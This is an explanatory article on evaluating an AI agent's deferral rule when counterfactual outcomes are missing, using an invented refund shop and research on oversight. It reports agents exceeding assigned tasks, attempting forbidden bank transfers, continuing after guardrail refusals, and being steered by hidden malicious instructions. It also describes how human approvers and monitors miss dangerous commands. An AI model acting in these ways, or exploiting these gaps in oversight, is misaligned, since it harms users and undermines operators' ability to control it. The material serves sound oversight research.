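# Training and Evaluating an AI Agent's Deferral Rule When Counterfactual Outcomes Are Missing

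## Which outcomes go unseen when an agent acts or defers

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as issuing a payment, editing a file or sending a message. An organisation can have a person approve every action, which is slow and expensive, or let every action through, which is risky. A deferral rule is a compromise between the two. For each action the agent proposes, the rule either executes it without further checks or defers it, which means a human takes over the case before the action runs. In its simplest form, the rule is a threshold on a risk score.

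When an agent acts, nobody observes how a human would have handled the case, and when it defers, nobody observes what its action would have done. This makes it hard to tell from a log of past cases whether a different deferral rule would lead to fewer mistakes. The two rules' results can differ only in cases where they choose differently, and for each of those cases the log contains the outcome of only one choice.

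Statisticians and economists encountered this problem in courts and banks well before there were agents to supervise. It has begun to appear in research on agents as a question of what to measure. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with a core of 120 papers, argues that the key question during an agent's run is whether behaving differently now would change the outcome, rather than how likely the run is to fail. The survey calls this quantity the intervention advantage. Measuring it requires comparing two outcomes of the same case, but a log records only one.

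### Two potential outcomes for every case

Take an online shop whose agent reads customers' requests and proposes refunds. A second program, the monitor, scores the risk of each proposal and sorts it into a low-risk or a high-risk band. The deferral rule then executes the proposal or passes the case to a reviewer, an employee who can approve the refund, change it or refuse it. The handling of a case counts as an error if the shop later has to put it right, because it paid money it did not owe or turned away a customer with a good claim. To keep things simple, suppose that every error in what the shop actually did comes to light in the end. (Real shops are not so lucky: a customer with a good claim may just leave.)

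Each case has two potential outcomes, one for each choice. Yᵢ(execute) is the outcome of case i if the agent's proposal runs, and Yᵢ(defer) is the outcome if a reviewer handles the case, with 1 for an error and 0 for none. The benefit of deferring is Yᵢ(execute) − Yᵢ(defer), which is 1 if the reviewer prevents an error, −1 if the reviewer introduces one, and 0 if the choice makes no difference. The log records only the outcome of the choice made, so one cannot calculate this difference for a single case and can at best estimate its average over a group.

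The notation assumes that the outcome of a case depends on the decision applied to it, not on how anyone reached that decision or on what happened to other cases. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), a commentary on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, states this assumption explicitly. For refunds, it is doubtful that other cases have no effect. A reviewer who receives five times as many cases will probably spend less time on each, in which case Yᵢ(defer) depends on how many other cases the rule defers. The example ignores this and holds the human error rates fixed at any workload.

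Crossing the two possible handlers with the two choices gives four cells, and two of them stay empty.

| | Cases the rule executed | Cases the rule deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the agent's action | observed | empty: the action never ran |
| Outcome of the human's handling | empty: no human took the case | observed |

More information is missing when the agent acts than when it defers. The agent makes its proposal before the rule chooses, so a deferred case lacks only the proposal's consequences. An executed case lacks both the reviewer's decision and the consequences of that decision. D'Amour draws a similar contrast between systems that analysts can backtest and systems that they cannot. An analyst can run a program over old cases to see what it would have recommended, but cannot recover the decision a person would have made at the time.

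An audit could fill the agent's empty cell by establishing the correct refund for every deferred case independently of the reviewer. The shop could then mark the agent's stored proposals right or wrong, but the example assumes that it runs no such audit. When a reviewer pays half the sum or asks for a receipt first, the shop learns the result of that decision, but not what would have happened if it had paid in full at once.

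### Selective labels: from bail to refunds

The standard example of such a gap is a judge's decision, after an arrest, about whether the defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) point out in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that judges make this decision millions of times a year. Each decision hinges on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, and a statistical model might predict this better than the judge. Checking would require comparing the model's predictions with what defendants went on to do, but a defendant in jail has no opportunity to miss a court date. The data can therefore show the kind of misconduct the judge is trying to predict only for defendants who were released.

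*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. The labels, which in this case record whether a defendant misbehaved, exist only for defendants whom judges released, and the model is supposed to outdo those same judges. The released defendants are not a random sample. If judges have any skill, the defendants they release are safer than the ones they jail, partly for reasons that no file records, such as how a defendant behaved in court. A test on released defendants therefore covers the safer part of the population. When the model would release someone whom the judge jailed, there is no outcome to test that decision against.

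D'Amour had the same problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that made very small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that the company's loan officers had made, its decision was easy to check because the repayment record showed whether the borrower defaulted. But its decision couldn't be checked when it would have approved a loan the officers had refused, because there was no repayment record.

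In both of these settings, outcomes are missing for only one of the two decisions. An applicant who is refused a loan cannot default on it, so the outcome of refusal is known without being observed. With deferral, outcomes can be missing for either decision. To evaluate a rule that defers more than the old one, the shop needs to know how humans would have handled cases that the agent settled. If the new rule executes more, the shop needs to know what the agent would have done in cases that humans settled. It cannot learn either from the observed outcomes of those cases.

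Every refund produces some observed outcome, which is not true of every bail decision. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) uses this difference to separate selective labels from bandit problems. In a bandit problem, the chooser repeatedly picks among options and sees only the payoff of the option taken. Selective labels also hide the outcomes of options not taken, but a rejection yields no observation at all. By this distinction, a deferral log is bandit feedback, and methods for learning from bandit feedback apply to it. As with bail, however, the cases are selected, because a deferral rule deliberately sends reviewers the difficult ones.

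### What learning to defer takes for granted

A line of machine-learning research already deals with the question of when a model should hand over to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced it under the name learning to defer. Before them, work on rejection learning had let a classifier pass on a case at a fixed cost, so that it passed whenever it was unsure enough. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed cost with the loss that the human actually incurs on the case. Let sᵢ be 1 if the model passes case i to the human and 0 if it answers itself. Training then looks for the model and the passing rule that minimise

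Σᵢ [ (1 − sᵢ) · ℓ(Yᵢ, Mᵢ) + sᵢ · ℓ(Yᵢ, Hᵢ) ]

where Yᵢ is the true label, Mᵢ the model's prediction, Hᵢ the human's prediction, and ℓ a loss that grows as the prediction departs from the truth. (Yᵢ without brackets is a fact about the case, such as whether a patient has a disease, and not a potential outcome.) If the human's loss is the same in every case, the formula reduces to rejection learning.

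Rejection learning and learning to defer can give opposite advice when the human is less accurate than the model on cases the model finds hard. Suppose a model is bad at recognising a non-pigmented form of melanoma. Rejection learning would pass these cases to a doctor, but Madras and colleagues observe that if the doctor is even worse at them, it may be better for the model to answer despite its uncertainty. Similarly, if a refund agent errs in 20% of high-risk cases and reviewers err in 25%, deferring those cases increases errors even though the monitor's risk score is still high.

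So an accurate monitor solves only half the problem. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) make a broader version of this criticism of decision systems in courts, hospitals and schools. Developers benchmark most of these systems for predictive accuracy, but some accurate systems still fail to improve outcomes for anyone.

Learning to defer is difficult with only a log because sᵢ can take either value for the same case during training, so the formula needs both losses for every case. Computing them requires the true label and the human's prediction each time. Madras and colleagues did not have such field data. Citing the difficulty of obtaining and evaluating real decisions, they used what they call "semi-synthetic data", with three simulated decision-makers: one highly accurate, one strongly biased, and one whose accuracy varied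 between groups of people. This is a reasonable way to test a learning method, but an operator would still need to find the labels or human predictions missing from a real log.

Later work largely kept the requirement. Mozannar and Sontag extended the method in 2020 to problems with more than two classes and supplied a surrogate loss, a function that is easier to minimise and leads to the same best solution. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) reviews both papers and concludes that learning to defer cannot improve a deferral system that is already running. Its example is fraud detection for online merchants. Human analysts have time to review a small fraction of purchases, perhaps 5%, and they get the ones the model is least confident about. The other purchases have no human prediction. The true label can also be missing, because nobody finds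 out whether a declined purchase would have been fraudulent.

Mozannar and Sontag anticipated part of this problem. By Leitão and colleagues' account, they suggested fitting a model of the human on the cases that have human predictions and using it to fill in the missing predictions. Leitão and colleagues object that this breaks down when the two groups of cases differ, as they will whenever the assignment was not random. How much the difference matters depends on whether the log records what the groups differ in, as the refund example shows.

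### The refund log and the totals behind it

The shop's agent has proposed 10,000 refunds. The figures are invented, and the error rates are ones that the shop itself does not know.

| | Low-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed refunds | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Agent's true error rate | 2% | 20% |
| Human's true error rate | 5% | 10% |
| Share that the logging rule executes, at random | 95% | 10% |

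The logging rule is the deferral rule in force while the log accumulated. Under this rule, the agent executes 7,600 low-risk refunds with 152 errors and 200 high-risk refunds with 40 errors, an overall error rate of 2.5% (192 of 7,800). It defers the remaining 400 low-risk and 1,800 high-risk cases to reviewers, who make 20 and 180 errors respectively, an overall error rate of 9.1% (200 of 2,200).

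Ending deferral would raise the shop's errors from 392 to 560. A manager who compares the two percentages would probably expect the opposite, because the agent seems almost four times as reliable as the staff. If the agent's 2.5% error rate held for all 10,000 refunds, the shop would have only about 246 errors. Filling in the two cells that the shop cannot see shows why this estimate is too low.

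| | 7,800 executed cases | 2,200 deferred cases | All 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors | 192 (2.5%) | 368 (16.7%), unseen | 560 (5.6%) |
| Human's errors | 400 (5.1%), unseen | 200 (9.1%) | 600 (6.0%) |

The manager compared the top-left cell with the bottom-right cell, but the two cover different mixes of cases. Of the executed cases, 97% are low-risk, while 82% of the deferred cases are high-risk. Ending deferral would affect only the deferred cases, so the relevant comparison is between the two cells in the second column. Reviewers made 200 errors on those cases, and the agent would have made 368. Ending deferral would therefore add 168 errors, raising the total from 392 to 560.

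The manager is right that the agent is better than the humans on average. Over all the refunds, the agent would make 560 errors and the humans would make 600, a gap of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 6.6 in the raw figures. But this ranking has little to do with the choice at hand, because a deferral rule can split the work between them.

| Rule | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Execute everything | 560 | 5.6% |
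| Defer everything | 600 | 6.0% |
| Logging rule | 392 | 3.9% |
| Defer exactly the high-risk cases | 360 | 3.6% |

The last rule is the best possible with these two risk bands. Reviewers lower the chance of an error by 10 percentage points in the high-risk band and raise it by 3 points in the low-risk band. Compared with the logging rule, the last rule prevents 12 errors by giving the agent the 400 low-risk cases that now go to reviewers, and another 20 by sending reviewers the 200 high-risk cases that the agent now decides.

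The shop could have worked this out from its own log. In the low-risk band, the log has 152 agent errors in 7,600 cases and 20 human errors in 400, matching the true rates of 2% and 5%. In the high-risk band, it has 40 agent errors in 200 cases and 180 human errors in 1,800, matching the true 20% and 10%. A real log would match the true rates only up to chance, and the rate based on 200 cases would vary the most. Weighting estimators reach the same result by giving more weight to cases whose treatment was rarer. The true rates can be recovered because the logging rule chose at random within each band, so executed and deferred cases in the same band were alike.

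This also limits the objection to filling in human decisions. A model of the reviewers that ignores the risk band would apply their 9.1% error rate to the executed cases and predict 709 errors instead of the true 400. A model that accounts for the band would predict the correct number. Non-random assignment biases the results when the cases differ in a relevant factor that the analysis omits.

### Propensity, overlap and hidden information

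Whether a log can support such a repair depends on how the logging rule made its choices. The propensity is the probability that the logging rule made a given choice in a given case. In the low-risk band, it is 0.95 for execution and 0.05 for deferral, and in the high-risk band, it is 0.10 for execution and 0.90 for deferral.

Overlap means that every choice the target rule (the new rule under evaluation) may make had a positive propensity in similar cases. The refund log meets this condition for any rule the shop could base on the two bands, although only 200 cases show how the agent does with high-risk refunds. If the shop had used a strict threshold, executing every low-risk refund and deferring every high-risk one, it would have been running the best rule in the table. It could not have known this, because its log would have contained no high-risk refunds carried out by the agent and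 no low-risk refunds handled by a human. Without overlap, an analyst has to rely on assumptions or on bounds for the missing rates. Lack of overlap also affects learning. Wei cites a result by Kilbertus and colleagues that a deterministic policy, commonly made by putting a threshold on a model's output, may prevent later policies from ever matching the best attainable one, while a policy that keeps exploring leaves that possible.

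Hidden information is any fact that influenced the decision to defer, bears on the outcome and is missing from the log. Suppose the 200 high-risk refunds had been picked for execution by a supervisor rather than by chance. The supervisor read the customers' messages, approved the requests that sounded genuine, and kept no record of the messages. The agent might then err in only 10 of the 200 cases, so its error rate in the log would be 5%, although its true rate in that risk band is 20%. Sorting by risk band would not correct this, because the executed refunds would differ from the deferred ones within the same band.

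People who decide about cases often know things of this kind. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) mentions the social worker who weighs what came up in a phone call before recommending an investigation, and the physician with a test result that has not reached the model. Madras and colleagues assume throughout that the human sees more than the model does, which in their set-up is one reason to defer. A reviewer's extra knowledge biases the comparison only when it also affects who gets the case. In bail data, that effect is hard to separate out because the judge looks at the defendant and decides on release in the same act. If the deferral rule is a program that reads only logged inputs, the reviewer's extra knowledge cannot affect who gets the case unless someone overrides the rule.

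## Defining the loss and deciding what to log

An operator choosing between deferral rules needs a measure that covers both the damage from mistakes and the reviewers' time spent avoiding them. An error count omits that time and gives a $5 overpayment the same weight as a $5,000 one.

### The loss of a rule and the best possible rule

Let x stand for everything a deferral rule can read about a case, such as the proposed action and its risk score. Let d(x) be the rule's choice, with 0 for execute and 1 for defer. (If the rule chooses at random, d(x) is its probability of deferring.) The expected loss of the rule is

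V(d) = E[ (1 − d(x)) · L_agent(x) + d(x) · (L_human(x) + c) ]

where L_agent(x) is the average loss in cases that look like x if the agent's proposal runs, L_human(x) is the average loss if a reviewer handles them, c is the cost of one review, and E averages over the incoming cases. If every error costs 1, the two L terms are simply the error rates of the agent and the reviewers. If some errors are worse than others, the loss can be a sum of money.

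Apart from c, this is the learning-to-defer loss of Madras and colleagues, averaged over cases. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag let the loss from deferring depend on the case, the right answer and the expert's prediction. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), Soen, Thobaben and colleagues use one term for calling the expert and another for the expert's mistakes, as the formula above does. They also hold the model fixed and learn only the deferral rule, because retraining a large model can be prohibitively expensive. A company that rents its agent's model also has to treat the model as fixed and learn only the deferral rule.

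Multiplying out the formula gives the best rule:

V(d) = E[ L_agent(x) ] + E[ d(x) · (L_human(x) + c − L_agent(x)) ]

The first term is the loss from executing everything, which no deferral rule can change. The second term adds the bracket for every case the rule defers. The total is therefore smallest when the rule defers exactly the cases in which the bracket is negative:

defer when L_agent(x) > L_human(x) + c

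If the two sides are equal, either choice will do. Soen and colleagues call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on classifiers that can decline to answer.

Suppose an average refund error costs the shop $50 and a review costs $2, so c is 0.04 errors. In the high-risk band, the agent's error rate of 0.20 exceeds the reviewers' error rate plus c (0.10 + 0.04), so the shop should defer. In the low-risk band, the agent's error rate of 0.02 is below the reviewers' 0.05, so the shop should execute even if reviews were free. Deferring all the high-risk refunds and no others costs $22,000 for the 10,000 cases, compared with $24,000 under the logging rule and $28,000 with no deferral. If a review cost more than $5, the best rule would be to execute every refund. The earlier error totals correspond to c = 0.

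The weights in the loss can largely determine which rule is chosen. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) labelled 125 actions of a coding agent, most of them hard to judge. Turan assigned a loss of 50 to running an action that the agent should never take, 5 to running one that needed approval, and 1 to escalating a safe one to a human. With those weights, the threshold on a language model's risk score that minimized the total loss escalated nearly every action. Turan acknowledges that less lopsided weights would have moved the threshold. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for judging changes to a deployed agent from its logs. Zhao, Xu and colleagues warn that an operator could pick a loss that favours the change it wants, and they recommend declaring the loss and the decision rule before looking at the results.

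The derivation also assumes that L_human(x) doesn't depend on how many other cases the rule defers. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. The best threshold escalated 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while escalating everything let through 57%. Turan assumed this decline rather than measuring it, so the simulation isn't evidence of how fast real reviewers tire. But if they do tire, an operator can't find the best rule by considering each case separately.

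To see what a log leaves unknown, compare a target rule d with the logging rule d₀:

V(d) − V(d₀) = E[ (d(x) − d₀(x)) · (L_human(x) + c − L_agent(x)) ]

The operator knows both rules, can measure c by timing the reviews, and can compute V(d₀) by averaging the losses that occurred and adding the cost of the reviews. An ordinary log lacks L_agent for the cases humans handled and L_human for the cases the agent handled. To estimate the gain from deferring exactly the high-risk refunds, the shop would need these missing losses for 600 of the 10,000 logged cases.

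### What the operator learns after each choice

The refund shop eventually sees the loss from whichever choice it made. Other agents give their operators less feedback, or feedback on different cases.

| What the operator sees | Example | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of executed actions only | An agent proposes deleting old files, and a refused deletion leaves the files where they are | Whether a refused deletion would have destroyed something useful |
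| Correctness of deferred proposals only | An agent assigns invoices to accounts, and a bookkeeper does the deferred ones from scratch | Whether the agent was right about the invoices it booked alone |
| Loss of the choice made | The refund agent | The loss that the other choice would have caused |
| Nothing until an audit | An agent grants employees access to documents, and wrong grants come to light at a yearly check | All losses before the audit, and afterwards those in cases the auditors skipped |

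File deletion is like bail and lending in that the operator learns about the agent only when it acts. With invoices, the operator learns when the agent defers instead, because the bookkeeper's entry shows whether the agent's proposal was right, provided the entry is correct. This works only because the correct account for an invoice doesn't depend on who books it. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish targets that depend on the decision from those that don't. A customer's reaction to a refund does depend on the decision, so a reviewer's successful handling is weak evidence of how the customer would have reacted to the agent's proposal.

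As a result, deferring more cases gives the operator more information about the invoice agent and less about the file-deleting agent. For the agent that grants access, deferring or acting makes no difference to what anyone learns until the auditors check the grants. If they check a random sample, their findings also apply to the rest, but if they check only grants that drew complaints, the findings again cover a selected group.

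The outcomes an operator sees also depend on what deferral means. In the refund example, it means a full handoff, which reveals only the human's result. Many coding agents instead ask the user for permission to act. If the user approves, the action runs and its outcome appears as if the agent had acted alone, but a rejected action never runs, so its outcome stays unknown. Approval prompts therefore supply some of the agent's missing outcomes, but only for actions that somebody thought were safe.

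Suppose the shop's reviewers could only approve or reject. They get 1,800 high-risk proposals, 360 of them wrong. They approve 1,500, including 120 wrong ones, and reject 300, including 60 that were right. (These 180 mistakes match the reviewers' 10% error rate.) The approved proposals have an error rate of 8%, although the agent's true error rate in this band is 20%. If the shop pools them with the 200 high-risk refunds that the agent handled alone, it gets 160 errors in 1,700 cases, or 9.4%, which would make the agent look slightly better than the reviewers. The log must therefore record whether each action ran with or without a reviewer's approval.

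### Why a verdict cannot stand in for an outcome

The reviewers' verdicts are an unreliable way to fill the remaining gap. Counting each approval as a correct proposal and each rejection as a wrong one would put the agent's error rate in the example at 16.7% (300 of 1,800). This is close to the true 20% because the 60 good proposals that the reviewers rejected offset half of the 120 bad ones that they approved. Less attentive reviewers could reject almost any number of proposals, and the estimated error rate would change accordingly.

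*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement about its own coding agent, reports a test of reviewers' attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers blocked the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode, a classifier that approves or blocks actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Because Anthropic chose the commands, it knew the right answer without relying on anyone's verdict, which is not possible with an ordinary approval log.

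The testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan assumed this kind of decline, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. It published the study to explain why auto mode would replace permission prompts as the default on several paid plans. It also reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code). The testers had no project of their own to lose in the test environment, so the 13.6% may understate how carefully developers guard their own machines. Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which could be sensible if nearly all the commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code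 presents.

If both figures held together, a user's approval would be little evidence that a command is safe. As a rough calculation, suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are for dangerous commands. Users who catch 13.6% of these would reject 14 and approve 86. If users approve 9,700 prompts in all, about 0.9% of the approved commands would be dangerous, compared with 1% before review. Only 14 of the 300 rejected commands would be dangerous.

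An independent study also found people approving actions they had not asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group set advance rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. In that group, 148 of the excessive actions went through, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked. The group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action, and 14.5 points less than an automated reviewer. People deciding case by case thus blocked about 6 points more than the automated reviewer, which does not support Anthropic's ranking of people and software. However, Yan's study was far smaller than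 Anthropic's and involved everyday errands rather than code.

Even attentive reviewers can disagree. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly compliant reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.52. Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for people, but a verdict depends on the reviewer as well as the action.

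A deferral rule trained on approvals would learn to predict what reviewers let through. If they approve 97% of proposals, a rule that executes everything matches their decisions 97% of the time and looks excellent by that measure. A rule trained on the verdicts in Anthropic's test would learn that most clearly dangerous commands are fine to run. If session length were also an input, the rule might learn to be more permissive later in the session, when the reviewers had stopped reading.

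Tests that draw on verdicts have a similar gap. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post from Anthropic, reports that the company's classifier missed 17% of real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. The sample was 52 actions that an employee had denied or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it could not include overreach that nobody noticed. The true miss rate might be higher or lower, depending on whether the classifier tends to miss the same cases that people do.

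### What happens after a block

A count of blocked actions is an equally unreliable measure of harm prevented, partly because a blocked action may have been harmless. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested AttriGuard, a guardrail against malicious instructions hidden in text that an agent reads. It checks whether the agent would make the same tool call if the outside text had less influence. In matched trials, AttriGuard blocked 113 of 240 actions that the user had authorised and 87 of 240 that the user had not. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so in these trials a block was not evidence that the action was unauthorised.

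A blocked action might also not have led to harm. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older open models a simulated bank account with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. The simulation either blocked forbidden transfers or recorded them and let them through. In scenarios that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer 82% of the time when the simulation blocked them. When the simulation let them through, Llama completed a violation 41% of the time. Counting each scenario with a blocked attempt as one prevented violation would therefore give twice as many violations as occurred without blocking. Yu and colleagues stress the opposite danger, that a log of completed violations does not show how often an agent attempts them. An operator needs to count attempts and completed violations separately.

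Finally, the agent may carry on after a refusal. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a stopping gate, which ends the episode when it blocks an action, from a retry gate, which blocks the action but lets the agent try again. Claude Code's auto mode is mostly a retry gate. Anthropic explains that a refusal goes back to the agent with an instruction to find a safer path. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a human takes over, or the program ends if no human is there. A mistaken refusal is therefore a minor problem, since it usually requires only one more attempt. But the agent can still cause harm after a refusal. For one retry gate on a coding agent, Zhao and colleagues found harm in 16.5% of live episodes, whereas treating every refusal as the end of the episode would have predicted 10.0%.

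Ahad and colleagues examined what agents did after AttriGuard blocked a proposed action. They ran 14 tasks with AttriGuard on and off, using outside text that was clean, agreed with the user's request or conflicted with it. They repeated each combination five times, for a total of 420 runs. When the text conflicted with the request, AttriGuard blocked 13 proposals for the unauthorised action that the researchers were tracking. In 12 of those runs, the agent still achieved the result the user had authorised. AttriGuard also blocked nine authorised proposals, and none of those nine runs produced the authorised result.

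Counting every block as a success would give 22 successes. Twelve of them were worth more than that count implies, because the agent abandoned the unauthorised action and also completed the task. The nine blocks of authorised actions kept users from getting a legitimate result. These are small numbers from one guardrail, and the ratios may not carry over to others. Under conflicting text, unauthorised outcomes fell from 17 to 2 in 70 runs, which is a fairly clear effect. Authorised outcomes rose from 38 to 47 in 70 runs, but the confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 11.4 percentage points to a gain of 38.6.

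If a gate blocks actions without passing them to a human, the loss from blocking replaces L_human(x) + c. This loss must cover everything up to the end of the episode, including later attempts, the harm they do and the tasks they leave unfinished, so a log that ends with the refusal does not contain it.

### What to record for each decision

Existing logs often lack the information needed to evaluate a deferral rule. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) scored agent traces on how much of a decision someone could reconstruct from them. Across four inputs, the scores ranged from 0.458 to 0.833 on a twelve-field scale that Solozobov devised, and no trace met the conditions for replaying the decision under changed circumstances. The sample is small, but Solozobov also quotes earlier work by Nian and colleagues, who found that agents' logs are often missing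 approvals, retries and handoffs, the events that an evaluation of a deferral rule depends on.

The operator should record each decision when the rule makes it, then add the verdict and the outcome as they arrive. Each new attempt should link to the refusal before it, so that the eventual outcome counts towards the whole case. The log should also show whether the check ran. In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, an intervention could switch off the check on the agent's next step, and 18 of 168 privileged calls ran without it.

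A random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, is useful only alongside the machine's settings. Using the logged inputs and seeds, Zhao and colleagues reproduced all 99 episodes with the same model, but only two after a change in the low-level code that runs the model. They also prove which fields an exact replay requires.

The list below shows the record of one refund. The reviewer halved a payment that the agent had got right.

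| Field | Example | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Refund $80 for a damaged lamp | A later audit can check the agent's proposal even if it never ran |
| Score | 0.83, high-risk band | The target rule will probably use the score, and an updated monitor may not give the same one again |
| Rule version | Version 7 | A new threshold changes which cases reach reviewers, so the analyst must keep the periods apart |
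| Propensity | Defer 0.90, execute 0.10 | Estimates for a new rule weight each case by the probability of the choice made |
| Information shown to the reviewer | Customer's message, photo, agent's summary | The analyst can see what the reviewer knew and the rule did not |
| Verdict | Changed to $40 after 50 seconds | Approval, change, rejection and handoff reveal different outcomes, and the time taken helps to measure c |
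| Reviewer identity | Reviewer 12, 61st case of the day | Reviewers differ in strictness and may tire |
| Outcome with its time | Customer objected on day 9, shop paid the other $40 | Without a date, a recent case with no complaint yet looks like a success, and in a longer episode nobody can tell whether harm came before or after a block |
| Random seed | 52817, with model and machine settings | An analyst can confirm that chance made the choice, and can rerun the agent under the same conditions |

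## Randomising some decisions and estimating a new rule from them

The refund log could be used to compare rules only because some low-risk refunds went to reviewers by chance and some high-risk ones ran by chance. An operator whose rule is a strict threshold has to add this randomness deliberately, either by having people review a random share of the actions the rule would have executed or by executing a random share of the actions it would have deferred.

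### What the two experiments cost

Random review mostly costs reviewers' time. Random execution risks the harm that the deferral rule exists to prevent.

Suppose the shop starts from its best rule, which executes every low-risk refund and defers every high-risk one. If it sends 5% of the low-risk refunds to reviewers, it pays for 400 reviews at $2 each. The reviewers make 20 errors where the agent would have made 8, and the 12 extra errors cost $50 each, so the experiment costs $1,400. If the shop instead executes 10% of the high-risk refunds, the agent makes 40 errors where the reviewers would have made 20. The 20 extra errors cost $1,000, but the shop saves $400 on 200 reviews, so the net cost is $600. Running both experiments turns the best rule into the logging rule, which therefore costs $2,000 more.

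In this shop, the experiment that looks more cautious costs more, because reviewers do worse than the agent on low-risk refunds and a wrong refund costs only $50. The other experiment quickly becomes the more expensive one as the cost of errors rises. If a wrong high-risk refund cost $500, the 20 extra errors would cost $10,000, and the savings on reviews would offset little of that. Review costs are also fairly predictable, while a single bad execution can cost more than the operator budgeted for the whole experiment. The operator can limit this risk by capping the value of the actions it executes at random.

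### Four designs and the outcomes they reveal

Reviewers can also look at a case without taking it over. The designs below differ in which missing cell they fill.

| Design | What it adds to the log | What stays missing |
|---|---|---|
| Live random review: a reviewer takes over before the action runs | The human's handling of cases the rule would have executed, with its outcome | The agent's outcome in the reviewed cases |
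| Review after execution | A verdict on what the agent did | The outcome of a human's handling |
| Silent parallel decision: a reviewer decides while the agent's action runs, and the decision has no effect | The human's decision in executed cases | The outcome of that decision wherever it differs from the agent's |
| Random execution of reversible actions | The agent's outcome in some cases the rule would have deferred | The agent's outcomes for irreversible actions |

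Only live review and random execution produce a new outcome. Review after execution helps when errors would otherwise go unnoticed, as with the agent that grants access to documents. It then reveals the agent's outcome in executed cases, which the refund shop can already observe without review. It reveals little about what the reviewer would have done beforehand, especially if the reviewer knows how the case turned out.

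A silent decision, which a reviewer records but nobody carries out, shows the outcome of the reviewer's choice only in some cases. If the agent pays $80 and the reviewer would have paid $80 too, the observed outcome applies to both decisions. If the reviewer would have paid $40, nobody knows whether the customer would have objected. Silent decisions are therefore most informative when reviewers and the agent usually agree, and the cases where they disagree still need an audit or a live experiment. Reviewers may also take less care over decisions that have no effect.

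Limiting random execution to reversible actions makes it safer, but an early reversal can hide part of the outcome. If the shop cancels every wrong payment within the hour, it learns whether the agent's proposals were right but prevents the losses it wanted to measure. Irreversible actions still have a propensity of zero, so weighting cannot estimate their outcomes.

Whatever the design, a program should draw the random number after scoring the case and before any person opens it. Reviewers shouldn't be able to tell which cases were sent to them at random. If they treat those cases as a formality, the results won't show how well they handle cases they take seriously.

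### Letting suspected fraud through

Payment companies have run this kind of experiment for years. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018, Manapat explained how Stripe did it. Stripe scores each payment for fraud and blocks those with high scores. When it retrained its model on data from a period of blocking, the new model performed much worse. Manapat traced this to the blocked payments, which had no outcomes for the new model to learn from.

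The remedy was to let through a random sample of the payments the model would have blocked. Manapat illustrated the simplest version with made-up figures. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above the blocking threshold of 50, and the company lets a random 5% of these through. Of those 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each represents 20 payments, so an estimated 80,000 of the high-scoring payments are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50 and go through as usual. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

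Letting through a uniform 5% of the payments that would otherwise be blocked admits obvious fraud at the same rate as doubtful payments. Stripe moved to a probability that falls as the score rises, so that most exceptions lie near the threshold, where the outcome is least certain. Manapat suggested thinking of the experiment as a monthly budget for fraud that the company incurs on purpose. Stripe logged each payment's score, its probability of being let through, the original decision and the decision after the random draw. With this log, the company can evaluate any number of new models and thresholds, while an ordinary A/B test compares only the versions it runs.

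A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so single payments are not independent. Manapat therefore recommended allowing or blocking a whole payment session at once. The steep probability curve made the estimates unstable. A payment with a score of 100 might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of going through, and if it did, it counted as 10,000 payments. Stripe's estimates over a rolling 90-day window jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

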